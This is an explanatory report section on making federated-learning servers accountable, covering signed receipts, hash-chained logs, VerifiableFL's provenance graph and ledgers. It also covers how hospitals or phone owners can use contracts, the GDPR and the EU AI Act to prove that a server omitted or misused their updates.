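An attestation or a proof can show that a program correctly combined the updates it received. A hospital whose update never reached the program needs other evidence, which has to come from a record made during training. A provenance record links each released model to the inputs, rules and code that produced it. The record also has to show who vouched for each step if it is to be used to assign fault.

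### What the record contains

Rizzini and colleagues represent federated learning as an append-only transcript. It starts with the declared rules and the initial model. Each round adds the submissions, the set of those admitted, the aggregation result and the released model.

The table fills in this transcript for the earlier example of three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records. Their updates are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1, and the parameter starts round 12 at 2.00. An honest server would release 2.04, but this one leaves out hospital C and releases 1.95.

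| Entry | Contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Declared rules (once) | Members' public keys, training program, deadlines, grounds for exclusion, combining rule | All three hospitals and the server |
| Submissions | For each hospital, a commitment to its update and its number of records | The hospital, then the server as a receipt |
| Admitted set | A and B, with the reason for excluding C, if any | The server |
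| Aggregation | Weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and a commitment to the mean of −0.05 | The server |
| Released model | Hash of the model with the parameter at 1.95 | The server |

The model by Rizzini and colleagues leaves signatures optional, but a record meant to assign fault needs them, because anyone could have written an unsigned entry. Each entry must also name the round and its starting model. Otherwise, C could use its receipt from round 11 to support a complaint about round 12.

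Each party should keep what the other has signed. C has a reason to keep its receipt because it is evidence against the server. The server needs C's signed submission because it prevents C from later claiming that it sent a different update. In the transcript model, each client also adds its submission to the shared record, and the server later adds its account of the whole round. An auditor can then compare the clients' submissions with the server's account.

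The declared rules need as much care as the signatures. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed PeerReview, a general system for identifying which computer in a network broke the rules, and they stress that it can expose only breaches of the rules as written. In their example, users of a storage network declare how much space they will contribute. A user who declares zero is freeloading but breaks no rule unless the network sets a minimum. Likewise, if a consortium's rules let the server exclude updates "at its discretion", no record can show that an omission broke them.

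### A hospital says the server left out its update

Suppose hospital C complains about round 12. What it can prove depends on the operator's answer.

If the operator acknowledges receiving the update, C needs only two documents, both signed by the server. The receipt shows that a valid submission arrived before the deadline, and the admitted set omits C without giving a reason. If the rules required the server to use every valid submission, these documents prove a breach without C having to reveal its update.

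The server might instead list all three hospitals as admitted and still release 1.95. Combining the hospitals' commitments then reveals the error, because the result is a commitment to the true weighted total of 400, which gives a mean of 0.04.

If the operator denies receiving the update, C can disprove the denial with a receipt signed by the server. Without one, C has nothing signed by the server, and C's own signature shows only that it prepared an update at some point.

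The operator might also say that C's update failed a quality rule. Suppose the rule excludes any update more than 0.35 from the median. The median of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1 is +0.1, which is C's update, so the excuse is false. But C can't show this alone, because it doesn't know the other two updates. An auditor could ask all three hospitals to open their commitments, or the server could supply a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the rule correctly. If the project uses secure aggregation, the excuse fails because the server never saw the individual updates and couldn't have compared them.

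The record can also clear an honest server. Suppose the rules require each hospital to attach a proof that its update is within a size limit. If hospital C's proof is invalid, the server can produce C's signed submission, and anyone can check the proof and confirm that the server was right to exclude C.

Opening the commitments reveals the other hospitals' updates, and a hospital that wanted to see them might make a false complaint. The rules should therefore let only an independent auditor see the opened updates.

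### "Never sent" and "never received"

If C has no receipt, C may never have sent the update, the network may have lost it, or the server may have received and deleted it. In all three cases, C can produce a signed update and a log entry with a sending time of 14:05, because it can create both at any time. The server can just as easily produce a log without the message. The evidence is therefore the same, and a judge can't tell which of the three happened.

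C can't solve this by demanding a receipt before sending the update, because an honest server won't sign for something it hasn't received. C could send the update encrypted, wait for a receipt, and then send the key. The server would then have to sign before it could read the update, so it couldn't decide whether to sign based on the contents. But it could still deny receiving the key. However many steps the exchange has, the parties can always disagree about whether the last message arrived.

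Haeberlen and colleagues accept this limit and use two verdicts. A computer is "exposed" if there is proof that it broke the rules, and "suspected" if it has failed to acknowledge a message. Suspicion lasts only until the computer responds.

In a hospital consortium, C might give the unacknowledged update to its witnesses, other members that monitor the server. They would forward it to the server and ask for a signed receipt. If the server provides one, C has the evidence it needs and the suspicion ends. If the server doesn't respond, the witnesses tell the other members, who can refuse to work with it until it does. Nobody has to establish what happened to the first message, because the witnesses can see whether the server acknowledges the second.

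All this has to happen before the round closes, so the rules might require a receipt within ten minutes and allow another hour for delivery through witnesses. The method suits hospitals better than phones because phones often lose their connection, which usually explains a missing receipt.

A shared log can replace the witnesses. If C posts its submission before the deadline and the rules require the server to read the log, the server can't claim it didn't know about the submission. Posting only a hash isn't enough, because the server could still say that the update itself never arrived, and C could have posted the hash and withheld the update. C should instead post the encrypted update or deposit it with a third party that signs for it. For ResNet-18, the image network used in several of the earlier tests, this takes about 44 megabytes per round, which is practical for a file server but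 far too much for a public blockchain.

### Protecting the innocent

PeerReview is designed to eventually catch every party whose misconduct affects an honest one, and never to convict an honest party. Haeberlen and colleagues treat the second requirement as absolute: "no correct node is ever exposed by a correct node". The first is weaker, because some wrongdoers remain under suspicion forever without proof of guilt, and the system sometimes catches an accomplice instead of the party that started the trouble.

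This order of priorities makes sense for a consortium. If an unreliable connection could get a server convicted, no careful company would agree to run one. A hospital that wanted to harm the operator could also falsely claim that it never got its receipts.

In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) propose a general definition of accountability for protocols, including those for contract signing, voting and auctions. They prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. As *Automated Analysis of Accountability* explains, verifiability requires only that someone can detect that a protocol has failed to meet its goal, while accountability also requires identifying the parties that caused the failure.

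zkFDL, one of the blockchain systems that Rizzini and colleagues survey, has the weaker property. The server hashes the updates it received and announces the sum of the hashes. Each client then posts the hash of its own update to a program on the blockchain, which checks the total. If it is wrong, training can't continue. Everyone knows that something is amiss, but either a client posted a false hash or the server altered an update before hashing it. Clients in the published protocol don't sign the updates they send. If they did, an honest server could produce the signed update and show that its hash differs from the one the client posted.

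Gaps like this are easy to miss. When Kuesters and colleagues applied their definition to existing protocols, they found unexpected weaknesses, and one protocol was unusable in practice until they repaired it. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2019) presents a method for automating some of this checking. A consortium would benefit from commissioning such an analysis before it relies on a record in a dispute.

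### When the suspect keeps the log

It seems unwise to let the server keep the log of its own conduct, but PeerReview has every computer do just that. The log is safe because other parties hold signed fingerprints of it. Entry k has the hash

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

where sₖ is the entry's number, tₖ its type and cₖ its content, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so hₖ fixes the whole log up to that point. With every message or acknowledgement it sends, the computer includes a signed copy of the latest sₖ and hₖ, which takes up only 156 bytes.

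Suppose the server logs C's submission as entry 41 and B's as entry 42, and sends each hospital a signed hash. If the server later deletes entry 41, every hash from that entry on changes, and the log no longer matches the hash that B holds. If the server keeps one log for B and another for C, the witnesses can catch it by asking for a single log that contains both hospitals' signed hashes, much like the consistency proof described earlier.

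As with a transparency log, a server that doesn't respond leaves no proof of guilt, so the hospitals should copy the log regularly instead of waiting for a dispute. Haeberlen and colleagues found that full checking, in which every computer monitors others, is practical for up to several hundred computers, which is plenty for a consortium.

*Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems* (Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao, 2024) uses a similar chain of hashes without the signatures. After each pass through its data, a client stores its model in an ordinary database, along with a hash computed from that model and the previous hash. In simulations with ResNet-18 on two sets of small images, storing complete models roughly doubled the training time, while storing only the hashes added about 3%. On a set of celebrity photographs, where training took less time, the hashes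 added 44%.

Whoever controls the database can falsify this record by changing an old model and recomputing every later hash. The new chain will look as valid as the original. The chain is tamper-proof, as Gu and colleagues describe it, only if someone outside already holds a copy of the latest hash. The record also covers only the client's training, not the server's choices. In the dispute over round 12, it would help to show what C computed, but not whether the server received it.

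### VerifiableFL's graph of the training

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) records what both the clients and the server do. Each task, such as training a model, adding privacy noise or combining updates, runs in its own protected environment. When the task finishes, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs. The client or server responsible for the task then adds its own signature, so that an auditor knows who is accountable, and sends the record to a storage service.

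The auditor connects two records whenever an output of one has the same hash as an input of the other. The resulting graph for round 12 would look like this:

```
A:  train → add noise ──┐
                        ├─→ combine → new model
B:  train → add noise ──┘

C:  train → add noise
```

The auditor compares this with the graph the rules require and sees that C's update was never passed to another task. The other checks are equally mechanical. If the server used altered code, the code's hash won't be on the approved list. If someone changed an update in transit, the combining task will have an input with no source. If a hospital swapped its dataset between rounds, the data's hash will change.

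The graph alone shows the omission but not what caused it. C's output could be unconnected because C never sent it, the network lost it, or the server ignored it. An altered update may also have changed before it left the hospital or after it reached the server. Receipts would make attribution possible and should be fairly easy to add to the existing records.

VerifiableFL has low overhead compared with zero-knowledge proofs. When Guo and colleagues trained six models with four clients for ten rounds, it slowed training by less than 10% for five of them. One of these was GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, more than five times as many as the largest model timed for zkFL. The sixth, a small image network called LeNet, trained 29% slower because its training is so quick that the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Signing a record takes about 3 milliseconds,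 and hashing a gigabyte of data takes 0.7 seconds. Much of the remaining overhead comes from running tasks on separate machines and sending models between them.

The main obstacle is hardware. Guo and colleagues' protected environments, which they call "exclaves", contain no secrets, so an attacker who reads their memory can't forge a record. The signing key stays in a separate security processor on the chip. Building exclaves on AMD's current design would require a small change to that processor's firmware, but AMD doesn't let outsiders install modified firmware. The prototype imitates the security processor in software instead, so its timings are only estimates of how fast real exclaves would run, though probably good ones.

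Even real exclaves would depend on the signing key staying secret. Someone with a server's hardware key could forge records for that server, and the first-generation AMD processors that Guo and colleagues used in their tests are vulnerable to Shen and Qin's attack, described in the previous section. The storage service can't forge records, but it could lose or withhold them, so hospitals should keep their own copies.

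Exclaves also guarantee only that the code ran correctly, not that the data stays hidden. Hospitals that distrust the server's operator would still have to protect their updates, for example by adding noise before sending them.

### Ledgers that preserve false entries

Many proposals put the record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend by agreement. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish a passive role, in which the ledger only stores entries for later inspection, from an active role, in which a program on the ledger checks each proof and rejects the round if the proof fails. Most of the blockchain systems in their survey use the active role.

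zkFL is an example. The ledger checks the server's proof, then publishes a 32-byte hash of the result, and clients look for that hash before they start the next round. Publishing it costs about 20,000 units of gas, the measure Ethereum uses for fees, which is close to the minimum for any transaction. Checking proofs costs more. In zkFDL, it took 1.4 million units with ten clients and 1.8 million with twenty.

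An active ledger can reject a wrong sum, but it can't check a statement about events elsewhere. If the server enters "nothing received from hospital C" when C did send an update, the ledger will record the false statement. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same problem with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log may be in perfect order, and only other evidence, such as readings from nearby stations, can show that the report was false. The ledger does prove that the server made the statement, and when, which becomes useful once C produces a receipt showing otherwise.

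Hospitals are best protected if they write to the ledger directly, because the server can withhold any entries that pass through it. They should also ask who runs the ledger. On a private ledger, a large enough group of operators could block entries or change past ones. If the training contractor runs most of the machines, the ledger offers little more protection than a database the contractor controls.

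Federify, another system in the survey, avoids a dishonest server by having a program on Ethereum combine the encrypted updates. Any client can see whether its submission reached the public ledger, and nobody can quietly change the program. But every computer on the network has to repeat the work, so the method is practical only for very small models, such as Federify's naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier.

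### Why a replay may not match

An auditor with a complete record could run the computation again and compare the results. In PeerReview, witnesses do this by feeding the logged inputs to a trusted copy of the program, and they treat any difference in the output as proof of misconduct. This is fair only if the program always gives the same output for the same input, and machine-learning programs often don't.

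One reason is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor splits a sum among thousands of small units, and the order in which it adds their results can vary from run to run. The tiny differences then grow over many training steps.

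Hashes make this worse, because even close values such as 100 and 101 have completely different hashes. Gu and colleagues expect an honest rerun to reproduce the stored hash exactly. But Guo and colleagues warn that repeating the training may produce a different model even with the same code and data, which is partly why they record each step as it happens. Guo and colleagues are right about ordinary training on parallel hardware, so an auditor who treated every mismatch as tampering would blame honest parties.

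If the auditor accepted small differences, a dishonest server could make changes small enough to go unflagged. In the earlier example with a thousand clients and a size limit of 1, leaving out one client shifts the mean by at most 0.002, so the omission would always pass if the auditor accepted differences of that size.

Aggregation, the step that matters most to a client, is the easiest to repeat exactly because the server mainly adds numbers. If the updates are whole numbers, as they are in secure aggregation, the sum is the same in any order. The hospitals can agree on how to round the final average. To reproduce the privacy noise, the auditor needs the seed, the starting value from which the server generated it, but anyone who has the seed can also subtract the noise and undo the protection. The server should therefore commit to the seed before the round and reveal it only to the auditor.

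### What to keep, and for how long

Storing every update would make disputes easier to settle, and the storage would be affordable. Ten hospitals training ResNet-18 for 200 rounds would produce about 88 gigabytes of updates. But the archive would collect in one place the private information that federated learning was meant to keep apart.

The shared record should therefore contain only commitments, while each hospital keeps its own updates and the random numbers needed to open the commitments. If C loses these, it can still use its receipt and the admitted set to prove an unexplained omission, but it can't show that its update met the quality rule. After the complaint period, the hospitals can delete their updates and keep the record intact, because Pedersen commitments don't reveal the updates.

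Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least several months. Proof of misconduct remains valid after the logs are deleted, because anyone can check it without the rest of the log. However, a party under suspicion for never answering an accusation may regain its good standing once the log entries are gone. A hospital consortium will probably want to keep logs for longer, because faults in a medical model may take years to emerge and the law may require it.

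Signatures can also become harder to check as they age. Rizzini and colleagues point out that checking a hardware attestation depends on the manufacturer's services and on certificates that change over time. An auditor should check the attestation while those services still work, sign and date the result, and save the certificates with the record. Dates matter for ordinary signatures too. If the server's key leaks in five years, someone could use it to sign a false receipt for round 12, but couldn't insert that receipt into a log that the hospitals copied during that round.

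## Taking a complaint to partners, regulators or courts

A record of a breach is useful only if someone has to act on it. Hospitals can agree in their contract who must act and what must follow. A phone's owner usually gets only the company's standard terms and has to rely on legislation.

### What hospitals can agree in advance

The party that alleges a breach of contract normally has to prove it. In the earlier dispute over round 12, hospital C would have to prove what happened on a machine it can't inspect. A contract clause can shift this burden to the operator. For example, once a hospital produces a signed receipt for its update, the operator could have ten days to show that it used the update or had a declared reason to exclude it, after which the update counts as omitted. Missing records then count against the party that should have kept them. The clause should cover only records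 that the operator agreed to keep, because under secure aggregation even an honest operator never sees the individual updates.

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026) argues that any meaningful response to an incident depends on evidence of who acted, what changed and when, and on whether others can verify that evidence. A missing planted signal falls well short of this, since only the hospital can vouch for the test. But it could be enough to start an audit by an independent expert, while a penalty would require stronger evidence. To discourage frivolous complaints, the hospital could pay for the audit if the expert finds nothing wrong.

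The contract could also provide for a rerun. If C complains before round 13 begins, the operator can combine the three updates again and release 2.04 instead of 1.95. If C complains after round 40, the hospitals would have to return to the corrected round 12 model and repeat 28 rounds, because they computed those updates from models descended from the wrong one. A complaint period of perhaps five rounds would limit the number of rounds to be repeated.

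C could also leave the project, but its earlier contributions would remain in the model. The hospitals could instead replace the operator, if they can get the current model, any momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and the log. The contract should require the operator to hand these over.

DESCA, a model agreement that many EU-funded research consortia adapt, has a general procedure for misconduct. If the partners' assembly finds a breach, the project's coordinator sends the offender a notice to remedy it within 30 days. If the coordinator is the offender, the assembly appoints another partner to send the notice. This exception would matter in federated learning, because a lead client ran the server in most of the projects that Kuo and colleagues studied. But the assembly needs evidence to find a breach, so a consortium using such an agreement would need to add rules on record-keeping.

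### When the GDPR shifts the burden of proof

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers personal data, or information about identifiable people. Controllers decide why and how to process the data, and processors do so on a controller's behalf. Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they follow the law's principles, such as fairness, security and using data only for stated purposes. Article 24 requires them to take appropriate measures to achieve this.

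The EU's Court of Justice applied this duty to damages claims in a 2023 ruling about data that hackers stole from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate.

Leaving out C's update may break the contract, but it is hard to call a data protection violation, because the server uses less personal data than the hospitals agreed to. A server clearly violates data protection principles if it reconstructs a patient's scan from an update. Rizzini and colleagues read the GDPR and the AI Act as requiring organisations to demonstrate that training complied with their declared policies. That reading goes too far for an omitted update, because the GDPR requires a controller to show that it handled personal data lawfully, not that it computed the right average.

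The GDPR applies to updates only if they count as personal data. The Spanish data protection authority and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. They recommend assessing each system separately, because the risk of someone reconstructing the data varies.

A hospital's rights also depend on who runs the server. If the hospitals decide together what to train and hire a contractor to run the server, the contractor is their processor. Under Article 28(3)(h), their contract must require the contractor to provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance with that article, and to allow audits and inspections by the hospitals or an auditor they appoint.

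Article 28 also requires a processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, so the hospitals should put the rules for admitting and combining updates in those instructions. A contractor that broke the rules would then be violating its instructions, and the audit right would arguably extend to aggregation itself, as long as the updates are personal data.

If a lead hospital runs the server and helps decide the project's aims, it is probably a joint controller. Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree who is responsible for which duties, and lets patients exercise their rights against any of them. It doesn't give one joint controller a right to audit another, so the hospitals could have a statutory right to audit an outside contractor but not a partner whose own data is in the cohort. They can add that right by contract.

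The right to contest automated decisions is unlikely to help. Article 22 covers decisions that a machine alone makes about a person, with legal or similarly significant effects. A server that averages updates changes the numbers in a model but makes no decision about any particular person. If it automatically rejects C's update, the decision concerns a hospital rather than a person. Article 22 might apply later, for example if a bank let the finished model refuse loans. An applicant could then contest the refusal and ask about the logic behind it, but probably couldn't demand records of each training round.

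The existing GDPR still applies, but its rules may change. The EU's member states agreed their position on a reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22.

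### What the AI Act adds

Two duties in the EU's AI Act might seem to cover aggregation. Article 12 requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 53 requires documentation for general-purpose models.

The Article 12 duty doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because technical standards were late.

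| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

A system that goes on sale before the relevant date doesn't have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements for products such as medical devices if other EU laws provide equivalent protection.

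Even once it applies, Article 12 is unlikely to help hospital C. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system after release, so they mainly concern a system in use. The case is less clear for a model that continues federated training after release, because a training round could substantially modify it. The provider might then have to log that the modification took place, but Article 12 doesn't require a list of the updates that produced it.

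Article 53 does cover training. The version on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the provider to document the training process and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The annex listing the required contents, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes training methods and key design choices. A provider would therefore have to explain how it combines updates, but not which ones it used in a particular round. The article doesn't entitle clients to see the documentation, and authorities must keep it confidential. Most open-source models are exempt.

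The European Commission says it has had powers to enforce the rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. But a document written by the provider is not proof. Guo and colleagues point out that people still accept claims about training largely because they trust the provider's reputation.

The AI Act may not cover the server's operator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that provider duties fall on those who put a system into service or place a system or general-purpose model on the market. A contractor that only coordinates training might do neither.

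### What regulators have said about the server

The AEPD and EDPS discuss federated learning in detail in their joint report but say little about dishonest servers. They argue that the method improves accountability because controllers have clearer oversight of how others use their data. This is reasonable for the patient records that stay inside each hospital, but much less convincing for aggregation, which a hospital can't observe.

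The report's discussion of attacks on the model's integrity concentrates on false data and on updates altered on a client's device or in transit, and it relies on the server to detect them. The report also recommends protecting the server, but as a defence against attackers trying to extract personal data.

Some of its advice on data quality could make an omission harder to challenge. One method it suggests lets the server give more weight to clients whose data is statistically similar to the others'. A children's hospital could lose most of its influence under such a rule without any misconduct, so the contract should state how the server sets the weights.

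The AEPD and EDPS describe their report as factual, and it doesn't represent an EDPS policy position. A client can use it to explain the risks to a regulator but can't cite it as a ruling.

### The hospital whose update was left out

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires a server to record which updates it combined in each round, so C's strongest claim is under its contract. C should ask the operator in writing for the list of updates admitted to round 12. If the operator is a contractor acting as a processor, C can also invoke the audit right in Article 28 of the GDPR.

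C should act before the contract ends. The GDPR requires a processor to return or delete personal data at that point, whichever the controller chooses. If the hospitals choose deletion, the contractor may lawfully destroy updates that C needs as evidence.

C can alert a data protection authority, and may have to if it suspects that the server extracted patient records. As a controller under the GDPR, C generally must report a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. C can't use the GDPR's right of access, which belongs to individuals.

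The AI Act lets organisations complain to the authorities that supervise AI products, but C can't complain about missing Article 12 logs until the logging duty applies. Article 25(4), which the EU has postponed to the same dates, may be more useful. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the hospitals jointly market the model, they could use this agreement to obtain records from the contractor. The July 2026 amendments let authorities fine breaches of Article 25(4).

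If C sues for damages, it will usually have to prove a loss as well as the omission, for example that the model works less well for its patients. C would need to compare the released model with the one an honest server would have produced, which may require rerunning the training. C would not have to prove a loss if the hospitals had agreed in advance on a fixed payment for each omitted update.

### The phone owner whose data was targeted

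Suppose a phone's owner suspects that a keyboard company sent the phone a manipulated model to extract private messages. The company is the controller, and if the suspicion is correct, it has probably broken several GDPR principles. The AI Act is of little use because a small model that suggests the next word is not general-purpose and is not high-risk in ordinary use.

The owner can start by requesting access under Article 15. The company must confirm whether it processes the owner's data, provide a copy, and explain why it processes the data and who receives it. According to EUR-Lex, the company has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

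The owner should also ask which models the company sent to the phone, and when. A log entry showing that this phone received a special model is arguably personal data, because it records how the company treated the owner. A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice supports such requests. The court held that a customer of a Finnish bank could find out when and why the bank had consulted his data. The owner can't demand other people's updates, because the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others.

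The company may reply that it can't tell which data came from the owner, which could well be true if it uses secure aggregation and doesn't link updates to accounts. Under Article 11, the company must show that it can't identify the owner. The owner can then supply more information, such as an identifier from the phone. If the company still can't identify the owner, the right of access doesn't apply. But a server that deliberately targeted this phone must have had some way to single it out.

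Asking the company to delete everything could destroy the evidence. Under Article 18, the owner can instead ask the company to restrict its use of the data if the processing is unlawful, or if the company no longer needs the data but the owner needs it for a legal claim.

The next step is a complaint to a data protection authority, which can audit the company's systems and order it to provide information. An authority could compare the model sent to this phone with those sent to others, which the owner can't do alone. If the company kept no record of those models, the authority may be unable to reconstruct the attack, but it could treat the company's failure to demonstrate compliance as a violation in itself. The GDPR doesn't specify what a server should keep for each round, so it's uncertain how detailed the records must be.

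The owner can also sue for compensation under Article 82, but has to show that a violation caused harm, which is difficult when nobody knows what the server extracted. If the owner can show this, the company can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.
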